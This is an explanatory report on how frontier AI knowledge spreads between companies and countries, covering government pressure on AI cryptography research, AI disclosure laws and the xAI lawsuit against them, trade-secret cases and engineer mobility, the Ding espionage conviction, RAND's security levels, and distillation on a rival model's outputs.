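In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, that the companies do such work only through tightly defined teams that coordinated with the agency. The companies had told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the work.

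Accounts differ on whether the companies complied. The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused, Anthropic since October and Google since November. VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) did not announce a pause and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. AFP, in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), wrote that the statement appeared to confirm that the tests were continuing.

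The joint statement disclosed that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer methods that should withstand quantum computers. The companies had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published two attacks that its researchers found with an AI model. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them was much less risky.

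Even the December statement reveals to other codebreakers that the weaknesses exist, that AI can help find them, and that the post-quantum standards are the wrong place to look. As with nuclear weapons, that knowledge may encourage them to try. The companies could hardly avoid revealing this, because people need a warning before they will replace their encryption.

People who rely on the older cryptography have to make decisions without seeing the evidence. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complained that he had to rely on "whisper networks" and trust that the AI companies were not hiding attacks. He has to choose between replacing the cryptography of a large network, which takes a great deal of work, and waiting, which could be disastrous.

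The NSA may turn its request into rules. Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, and a right to see significant findings first. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects such rules to fail because foreign companies would do the research instead. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If so, leading developers no longer fully control which of their models they release.

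### Laws that require disclosure

Governments also push developers to disclose information. The European Union's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation on its architecture, training methods, data and computing, and to give it to regulators on request. The regulators must keep trade secrets confidential. Developers that release their weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act also requires developers to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand it, again with protection for trade secrets.

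The public gets much less information. Every developer must publish a summary of its training content, but the Act's preamble says the summary should be broad in scope rather than technically detailed, to protect trade secrets. How much the summary reveals depends on how the company fills in the form, and some of OpenAI's entries for GPT-6 Astra were vague.

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026 and has no trade-secret exception. The full text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) exempts only systems for security, for flying aircraft and for national defence. Everyone else must post a "high-level summary" of the data behind any generative AI system released to Californians since 2022, covering twelve items. These include:

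- the sources or owners of the data sets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- the number of data points, which the developer may give as a range
- whether the data includes personal information or material under copyright
- whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose
- whether it used synthetic data.

A follower would learn little from this about how to build a model. The list omits the proportions of the data mixture, the filtering thresholds, the order of training stages and the training compute. But the law introduces the list with "including, but not be limited to", and the legal publisher Conventus Law notes that it never defines "high-level", so a company can't be sure how much detail would be enough. Before the law took effect, industry groups objected that it would force companies to reveal proprietary information. Goodwin reports that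 one of them expected this to help large incumbents at the expense of startups.

Another California law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks but lets them black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This stops a company from hiding that it has left something out, but readers still have to take its reasons on trust.

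xAI sued to block AB 2013 on December 29, 2025. The next day it posted a short summary of its data that, in its own description, revealed no trade secrets. It argued that full compliance would reveal them, and that the state would then be taking its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids. It also argued that the law compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment and was too vague to follow.

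On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land (2026), Bernal accepted that a data set could be a trade secret but found xAI's complaint too general. xAI had argued that differences between companies' data sets affect competition, but had not alleged that its own data or cleaning methods were unusual. To get this protection, a company has to describe the secret specifically enough for a judge to distinguish it from common knowledge in the field. On the free speech claim, Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, which was not enough to block the law. Bernal also found too little in the record to call the law vague, and noted that xAI had used "dataset", a word it called unclear, throughout its own complaint.

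xAI appealed. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the appeal judges seemed sceptical at the hearing on November 18 and cited recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

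In considering the free-speech argument, the lower court applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a state must show that its law directly serves a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary. xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, wants strict scrutiny, a much harder test for a law to pass. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling on free-speech grounds could endanger nearly any disclosure law, including SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A ruling on trade secrets or vagueness could invalidate the training-data law, AB 2013, but would probably leave most of the others in force.

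The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) sets out the case for the disclosure law. The institute, which defends free speech, argues that large technology companies control what the public can learn about systems that shape its access to information, and that disclosure laws can break this monopoly. In the lower court, xAI had argued that no consumer could usefully evaluate a model from facts about its training data, a claim Judge Bernal found hard to believe.

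### Bostrom's argument about openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected more openness to be mostly good for the world in the short term, since any number of people can use a published idea at no extra cost. He worried about the period around the arrival of very advanced AI. For example, a developer that is nine months ahead and needs six months to make its system safe can do that work and still finish first. If published code and research have cut its lead to three months, it must either skip some of the precautions or let a rival overtake it.

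Bostrom therefore distinguished between kinds of openness. Sharing safety techniques and being open about goals seemed good in both the short and the long term. Sharing source code, scientific results and possibly information about capabilities could make the race tighter. But openness also makes it less likely that a single group gains sole control of the technology. How to weigh these effects depends partly on whether one cares most about people alive now, who gain from faster progress, or about all future generations, for whom avoiding a catastrophe matters more than avoiding a few years' delay.

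The argument assumes that a leader will use its lead to work on safety, but a company under pressure from investors may use it to get further ahead. Secrecy can also speed up a race if developers overestimate one another's progress. By contrast, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which Bostrom wrote with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model in which teams take more risks the more they know about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners. This result depends on assumptions, including that a single winner takes everything.

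Later work turned to misuse. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe questioned a habit that AI researchers had borrowed from computer security, where experts often publish flaws so that others can fix them. That works when a software company can send out a patch, but they argued that nobody can assume the same for AI research, since some harms have no quick remedy. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found fall between these cases because a remedy exists, but even these companies don't expect to finish moving their own systems to it before the first half of 2027.

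In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that the risk of releasing a model's weights should be judged against what people can already do without them. They found existing research too thin to make that comparison for most kinds of misuse. The equivalent question for a training method is how much sooner a careless developer would have it if the paper were published. Publication may save only a few weeks if that developer can hire someone who already knows the method.

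## Engineers who change employers, theft, and the limits of trade-secret law

A company trying to replicate a rival's product may hire an engineer who knows the rival's methods, but it may not ask the engineer to bring the rival's files. US law has to protect companies' secrets without tying people to one employer. These aims conflict for AI developers because much of what they want to protect is knowledge that employees take with them when they leave.

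### What counts as a trade secret

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue in federal court when someone misappropriates a trade secret connected with a product or service sold across state or national borders. The company has to show that the secret is valuable and that it took precautions to protect it. It also has to show that competitors don't generally know the information and can't readily find it out by proper means. Model weights and private training methods easily pass this last test, according to *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, a commentary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. Records of failed experiments can qualify as trade secrets too. The official comments on the uniform act that most states have adopted say that its definition of a trade secret includes research proving that a process will not work.

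Misappropriation means wrongfully acquiring, disclosing or using a trade secret. Improper ways to acquire one include theft, bribery, spying and persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy. A company that received a trade secret from someone else is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the secret had been wrongfully acquired or disclosed.

Independent discovery and reverse engineering are legal. A follower that arrives at a rival's training method through its own experiments owes the rival nothing, even if the rival found it years earlier and spent millions guarding it. A patent would stop the follower, but a patent holder has to publish the invention and loses the right after about 20 years. A trade secret can last indefinitely, but it can also end as soon as someone else works it out.

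The law professor Camilla Hrdy's article *Keeping ChatGPT a Trade Secret While Selling It Too* (2025) is about whether AI companies can sell a product and still keep it secret. A company that sells a machine can't claim secrecy for anything a buyer can readily learn by taking it apart. ChatGPT's users get only its answers, while the weights and code stay on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI can sell the product to millions of people and keep most of its workings secret. Developers also forbid reverse engineering in their terms of service, though violating those terms is a breach of contract, not in itself theft of a trade secret. Whether a rival may train a model on ChatGPT's answers is a separate and less settled question. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* cites warnings from Hrdy and another scholar, John Villasenor, that AI companies tend to claim too much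 as secret.

Engineers who change employers can keep using their general skills, such as telling a failing training run from one that will recover, but they may not write out a former employer's data mixture from memory. Much of what engineers know falls between these examples. Someone who remembers that a certain fix failed on a very large cluster will steer a new employer away from it, perhaps without thinking of it as a secret. A judge cannot use the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act to keep people out of a job merely because of what they know, and any conditions on the new job must rest on evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret.

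### Where employers can make engineers wait

A non-compete agreement bars an engineer from working for rivals for a time, so the employer doesn't have to separate the engineer's skill from its own secrets. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, does not enforce such agreements against employees. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, the state strengthened its ban in January 2024 by letting workers sue over these clauses, covering agreements signed in other states, and requiring employers to tell employees that their non-competes are void. Trade-secret law is one of the few tools California employers have left. Companies filed a record 1,552 federal trade-secret cases across all industries in 2025, about 20 percent more than in 2024.

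California also rejects the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, under which an employer argues that a former employee can't do a similar job elsewhere without using the employer's secrets. Many other jurisdictions accept it. In the best-known case, from 1995, PepsiCo used the doctrine to keep a manager out of a job at Quaker, which made Gatorade, for several months, though nobody had shown that he took any documents.

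Most American states enforce non-competes that a court finds reasonable. Massachusetts generally limits them to a year and requires the employer to pay part of the worker's salary or offer something else of value. Florida has allowed up to four years for some highly paid workers since 2025. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban nearly all non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a Texas court struck down the rule and the agency dropped its appeal. Chinese law permits non-competes of up to two years for senior managers, senior technical staff and others who hold secrets, provided the employer pays compensation each month. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some researchers in Britain to non-competes of up to a year while continuing to pay them.

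Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the methods an engineer remembers after a year away need almost three times as much compute as current methods to reach the same performance. Secrets short enough to fit on a page may also have become public by then, though the engineer's judgment stays useful for longer.

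There is good evidence that non-compete agreements discourage people from changing employers. Michigan began to enforce them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old statute. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) compared Michigan's inventors with those in states that still banned non-competes, and found that the Michigan inventors became less likely to change employers. The effect was strongest for people with narrow specialties or skills tied to one firm, which fairly describes people who train very large models. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's ban helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because knowledge spread as people moved. His claim is harder to establish because the two regions differed in many other ways.

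### xAI's case against OpenAI

In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left Elon Musk's xAI for OpenAI or accepted jobs there. xAI sued, alleging that two of them had copied source code and other confidential material around the time they accepted their offers. One was Xuechen Li, who had worked on reinforcement learning and post-training for the model Grok 4.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of xAI's trade-secret case against OpenAI in February 2026. Lin wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026). Lin thought the allegations might support a case against the former xAI employees, but not against OpenAI, their new employer (Courthouse News Service, *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft*, 2026).

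xAI tried again, concentrating on a presentation that Li allegedly gave to OpenAI engineers while applying for a job. It alleged that Li's slides covered training recipes, the methods that had given the best results and the problems that xAI had met in training. The first slide bore the words "confidential material".

Lin dismissed this version too, on June 15, and did not allow another attempt. The main reason was that xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that it was hearing trade secrets (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*). Employers routinely ask candidates about past work, and Lin did not want to expose them to a lawsuit each time. The label on the slide was not enough to show this knowledge, because Li might not have shown the slide or read it aloud, the engineers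 might have thought the label referred to Li's agreement to keep the job talks private, and a company can treat information as confidential even if it isn't a trade secret.

Lin added that even if OpenAI had known, xAI alleged only that OpenAI passively received the information, and "acquiring" a secret under the act requires active conduct. According to the *Mondaq* article, this part of the ruling will probably have more influence on later cases. A company that goes on to use a secret it knows to be stolen can still be liable, however, and other judges may read the act differently because a trial court's decision does not bind them.

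xAI had more success against Li personally. Early in a separate case, it obtained an order that kept him from working at OpenAI until it confirmed the deletion of its files, and OpenAI withdrew its offer. But as Beck Reed Riden points out, this also weakened the case against OpenAI, which could hardly have used Li's knowledge through a job that never began. In July, OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay $1,041,859.90 of its legal fees, arguing that xAI had brought the claim in bad faith.

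If the case had continued, xAI would have needed to prove that its secrets had shaped an OpenAI model. In older industries, signs of copying are often visible. Autodesk sued a rival whose software had the same odd bugs as its own. WeRide, a self-driving car company, won a preliminary order against a start-up founded by its former chief executive. An expert had testified that nobody could have developed the start-up's driving features independently in ten weeks. The start-up had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide.

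Such clear signs of theft are rare in a language model. Its weights aren't labeled with the training method that produced them, and rivals improve so often that a sudden gain in ability is weak evidence of theft. The best evidence would be the defendant's internal records, but a plaintiff usually sees those only after its complaint survives a motion to dismiss. xAI asked for a six-month pause to look for evidence in other litigation, and Lin refused, holding that a company must investigate before it sues.

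### Apple and OpenAI

Apple's lawsuit, filed on July 10, 2026, concerns devices rather than AI models. OpenAI is developing consumer hardware and has hired many Apple engineers. Apple alleges that one of them, Chang Liu, kept a company laptop, got into Apple's network through a flaw in its login system and downloaded dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI. It also alleges that Tang Tan, a former Apple vice-president who became OpenAI's chief hardware officer, asked candidates to bring "actual parts" to job interviews. Apple further alleges that OpenAI misled a supplier into thinking Apple had agreed to the use of a secret metal-finishing technique, then had the supplier use it. OpenAI and the two men deny wrongdoing.

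If Apple can prove all this, it will have shown the active conduct that was missing from xAI's complaint. Larson reports in *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions* that OpenAI agreed in October not to use the disputed secrets, after the judge indicated that he was likely to order it not to. Apple describes this agreement as an order. OpenAI did not admit, by agreeing, that it had used the secrets.

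OpenAI filed counterclaims against Apple on November 27. It accuses a former employee, who had come from Apple and later went back, of sending more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased OpenAI device to personal accounts. Apple says it found no evidence of this. OpenAI also accuses Apple of pressing suppliers not to work with it, and challenges the agreements that Apple's employees sign. These agreements bar people from recruiting former colleagues for a year, and OpenAI argues that they define private information so broadly that it includes almost anything learned at Apple. OpenAI says 400 people have left Apple for OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*.

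Apple was on the other side of this question in 2020, when it won a lawsuit brought by Hooked Media, a start-up whose former employees Apple had hired. The California court held that letting a company sue over a worker's use of their own knowledge would amount to imposing a non-compete after the fact, and OpenAI can now cite that decision against Apple.

Hardware is easier to protect in court than a training method. A judge can consider whether a particular battery or circuit board left the building, and can order a company to stop using a particular metal finish. An order not to use what an engineer remembers about reinforcement learning would be much harder to write, and compliance would be almost impossible to check.

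### The theft of Google's supercomputing secrets

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He copied confidential documents to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

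The documents described Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. A cluster's speed in practice depends on this engineering, most of which is unpublished. The Justice Department counted more than 2,000 stolen pages. At a later hearing, prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, the first convictions for AI-related economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. The evidence of Ding's interest in working with Chinese state bodies came mostly from the autumn of 2023, months after the last uploads. Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in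 ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* reports that in June Judge Vince Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer from this evidence that Ding already had that intention in the spring of 2023.

In August, Judge Chhabria acquitted former Google engineer Ding of economic espionage but upheld his convictions for theft. He wrote that the evidence showed Ding wanted to "make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). An appeals court had reached the opposite result on espionage in a 2024 case about turbine designs, reported in the Federal Reporter. The defendant in that case had sought money from Chinese local governments, told them how his ventures served national policy and sent the secrets to his business partner.

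On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to cover Google's losses of more than $189,000. The fine was $25,000 according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, but $2,500 according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years, according to Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. Anthony Levandowski, who took self-driving secrets from Google before joining Uber, was sentenced to 18 months in 2020. The judge in that case called it "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen", according to the U.S. Department of Justice, but President Trump pardoned Levandowski before he went to prison.

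The Justice Department has appealed to reinstate Ding's espionage convictions, and Ding has appealed his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

American courts have little power over companies in China, so the US government also used sanctions. On October 19 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan early funding. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies investing. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and attributed the country's AI progress to Chinese research, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

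Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, nearly two years after the first uploads. His lawyers told the court that Zhisuan no longer exists, so the theft may have given China little. It's unclear whether the prosecution stopped Zhisuan or whether a young company without Google's chips and engineers could have done little with the files anyway.

### How much engineers move

Most knowledge that leaves a company leaves legally. Dario Amodei and several of his co-authors on the GPT-3 paper left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Two of Anthropic's founders, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, had also co-written OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws. Anthropic released its first Claude model in March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief scientist and chief technology officer, later founded companies of their own.

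New companies with experienced staff can move fast. Arthur Mensch of Google DeepMind and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix of Meta founded Mistral in the spring of 2023, and in September it released a small model that beat larger ones from Meta. xAI hired its founding team from companies including DeepMind and OpenAI, and released Grok in November 2023. The underlying model, which xAI said it had worked on for four months, scored above GPT-3.5 on several standard tests. These founders also had money and chips, and much of what they needed was public in 2023, so one can't credit all of their speed to what they remembered. Still, knowing from experience which approaches were worth a large training run must have spared them some expensive mistakes.

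The departures may have hurt Meta. Business Insider reported that 11 of the 14 researchers named on the first Llama paper, including Lample and Lacroix, had left by May 2025. Llama 4, released that April, disappointed many users. Lost experience is one possible reason, but Meta had plenty of other engineers, and the project may have gone wrong for unrelated reasons.

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 percent stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive in charge of its new superintelligence group. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, but Meta disputed that its offers were generally that large. At the end of that month Zuckerberg announced 11 hires, most of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Wired reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research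 officer, told staff he felt as if someone had broken into their home and stolen something, although the hiring was not theft in law.

In January 2026, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, two co-founders of Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI. Companies sometimes license a start-up's technology and hire its leaders at the same time. Google did this with Character.AI in 2024, in a deal worth about $2.7 billion that brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer.

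Employers can reduce departures without going to court. The investment firm SignalFire (2025) estimated that about 80 percent of Anthropic's employees stayed for at least two years, compared with 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to move to Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to move to OpenAI. All these companies operate mainly under California's rules, so the differences must have other causes, such as pay, shares and whether people like the work.

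### Movement between the United States and China

Chinese developers recruit in the United States too. After 17 years at Google, Wu Yonghui joined TikTok's owner, ByteDance, in early 2025 to lead basic research on its AI models. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and later became chief AI scientist at Tencent. The research group MacroPolo tracked researchers with papers at a leading AI conference and estimated that the share of top researchers working in China rose from 11 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2022. That increase includes people who never left China, and a paper at an academic conference is weak evidence that someone knows how to train the largest models.

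DeepSeek built strong models with a team that had learned most of its skills in China, and it seems to have needed few engineers returning from abroad. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston (2025), of Stanford's Hoover Institution, traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on the company's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and only about a quarter had any experience in the United States. A few well-placed people could still have brought important knowledge with them.

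Chinese authorities have also begun to worry about losing knowledge. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that they had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal confidential information. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. This is a much stronger restraint than anything a California employer can impose, since it can prevent even a conversation at a conference abroad. But it can't stop knowledge from spreading between companies inside China, and it may discourage Chinese researchers abroad from returning.

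### What it would take to stop leaks

If the law acts mostly after the event, a developer has to limit what each person can take. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND tried to work out how much protection that would require. They listed 44 ways an attacker might obtain algorithmic insights, and 20 specialists judged whether each was feasible for attackers of different strengths. The researchers converted these yes-or-no judgments to a five-point scale, compared them with the judged strength of the defences, and adjusted the defences where the two didn't match.

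The result is five security levels. Each includes the measures of the level below it and answers a stronger attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Attacker's rough resources | Effect on the company's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person for several days, $1,000 | Slight |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, $10,000 | Slight |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten people for several months, $1 million; an insider has less money but better access | Noticeable |
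| 4 | Leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 people for a year, $10 million | Likely to change how the company operates |
| 5 | Top state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people for years, $1 billion | Likely to change how the company operates; may need government help |

The specialists were most concerned about people. They rated leaks through former employees and simple deception as feasible even for the weakest attackers, because these depend on the company's mistakes rather than the attacker's skill. Employees also reveal information in conference talks and ordinary conversation, without any attack. The court cases give these ratings some support, since Ding's thefts and the alleged thefts at xAI all involved insiders who already had access.

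The main defence in RAND's scheme is compartmentalisation, which means letting people see only what they need for their work. An engineer who knows one part of a recipe can take only that part to a rival. The company also has to restrict its AI tools, because a coding assistant that can read the whole code base may reveal one team's methods to another.

Limiting what engineers can see of other teams' work slows research. An engineer who can't see why another team's experiment failed may repeat it, or make a choice that doesn't suit another team's stage of training. At security levels 4 and 5, the measures include isolated buildings, government-style background checks and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of the best researchers might leave rather than accept them, and take their knowledge with them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting insights to conflict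 with productivity more than protecting weights does.

Whether the restrictions are worth it depends on how much leaks help rivals. Suppose leaks bring a follower forward by k months each year and compartmentalisation stops a fraction f of that. If it slows the leader's research by a fraction s, the leader loses 12s months of progress a year, so it gains only when

12s < f × k

If k is three months and f is two-thirds, the measures save two months a year, so they are worthwhile only if they slow research by less than about 17 percent. These numbers are invented, and a company would struggle to measure any of the real values. If a developer's rivals are far behind because they lack chips, its k is small and it has little reason to accept level 4.

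### The atomic comparison

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI companies guarded their secrets no better than ordinary start-ups. He expected China to obtain the most important secrets within a year or two unless security improved greatly. He thought these secrets would matter more than computing power, and that the United States was close to giving away its lead.

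The Soviet atomic bomb is the obvious precedent. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, insisted on compartmentalisation, but Oppenheimer persuaded him to let scientists at Los Alamos discuss their work fairly freely, because they could not solve the problems otherwise. One of those scientists, Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, a young physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also passed on information. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, years earlier than most American officials had expected.

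Estimates of the time the spies saved are fairly modest. In 1951 a committee of the US Congress put it at 18 months or more. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without them by 1951 or 1952, which means they saved two or three years at most. In 1951 Soviet scientists tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design, which suggests they could soon have managed without the American design. They copied the American design first because they knew it worked and were afraid of what Stalin would do if their own failed.

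Spying saved the Soviet atomic bomb project little more time because the hardest part was producing the fissile material. Even with stolen designs, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium. Its scientists also rechecked what the spies sent, partly because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the project, suspected that some of it might be false. A company trying to replicate a frontier AI product without enough chips is in a similar position.

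A saving of this size could matter much more in AI, where companies measure their leads in months. The Soviet crash programme took four years from August 1945. If it would have taken five and a half to seven years without spies, spying cut the time by roughly a quarter to two-fifths. The same proportion would save about three to five months for a company that needed a year to match a new model, and perhaps more, since code is easier to copy than a bomb.

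## Training on a rival's outputs

A follower that can't hire a leading developer's engineers can still buy the developer's product and train its own model on the product's answers. This is a form of distillation, with the rival's model as the teacher and the follower's as the student. Developers also routinely distil their own models. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini ones, as Helen Toner (2026), who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, noted in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

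Suppose a follower wants its model to get better at fixing software bugs. It first collects thousands of faulty programs with instructions to repair them, sends these to the teacher, and saves the answers. It then runs each repaired program and discards any that still fail, along with duplicates and refusals. Finally, it trains its own model on the remaining answers, adjusting the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to each token the teacher wrote.

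### Matching probabilities and imitating text

At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. A developer that can see all the teacher's probabilities can train the student to match them by minimising

loss = −Σ p(w) log q(w)

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for the token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Google researchers developed this method in 2015 for image and speech recognition.

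A developer that has only the teacher's text minimises

loss = −log q(w*)

where w* is the token the teacher actually wrote. Say the teacher gave "so" a probability of 60 percent, "therefore" 30 percent and "but" 10 percent. With the first method the student learns all three numbers at once. With the second it sees a single word, most often "so", and needs many similar passages to pick up how likely the others were. Averaged over enough of the teacher's text, the two losses are the same, so imitating text is a slower way to reach the same result.

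A paying customer of a closed model can use only the second method, because the service doesn't return the full probabilities. The machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert explains this in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, and considers most of what people now call distillation a form of synthetic data. Anyone can run an open-weight teacher and read the probabilities directly.

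### What the student's developer gets

Distillation lets a developer copy a model's behavior without learning the training method that produced it. Suppose a leading developer spends months finding out which practice problems and grading rules teach a model to test its code before handing it over. The model's answers then include tests in the right places. A student model trained on those answers picks up the habit, but its developer never finds out which problems or grading rules produced it, or which ones failed. When the leader releases a new model with better habits, the follower has to collect a new set of answers.

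The saving can be large because reinforcement learning is inefficient. A model may attempt a hard problem dozens of times before it succeeds, and the developer pays for every attempt, whereas a distiller can buy a transcript of only the successful one. American companies now spend more than half of their computing on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to an article in Hindustan Times.

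A model's worked reasoning is more useful for distillation than its final answers. The answer to a problem in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition, is a whole number below 1,000, which teaches a student model almost nothing about how to solve the next problem. The reasoning that leads to it can run to thousands of tokens, and shows how the teacher model broke the problem up, noticed a mistake and tried another approach. Each step is also small enough for a weaker model to learn to predict.

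A follower can also use the teacher model to score the student model's attempts, then use those scores in reinforcement learning. The follower gets some of the leading developer's judgment about what makes a good answer, but again no explanation of where that judgment came from.

### Measured gains

According to the same Hindustan Times article, a small model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model improved from 14.6 percent to 45.8 percent on a popular mathematics test. The article attributes this to a study published in July 2026 but gives neither the study's title nor what the researchers held fixed, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the examples and how much from other differences in training.

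Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) reported a better-controlled experiment in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*. They had DeepSeek's R1 write one solution to each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023. They then trained Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-32B on all the solutions, including the roughly 15 percent that were wrong. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, averaged over 32 runs, rose from 16.8 to 61.2 percent.

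They compared the result with three models that other groups had trained from the same base with reinforcement learning alone, on 8,000 to 57,000 problems. Those models scored 27.3, 41.9 and 50.6 percent. The tests were also the same, but the training problems, the amount of training and the teams differed. The distilled model's 920 examples also benefited from everything DeepSeek had spent on R1, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge in calling the sample counts not directly comparable.

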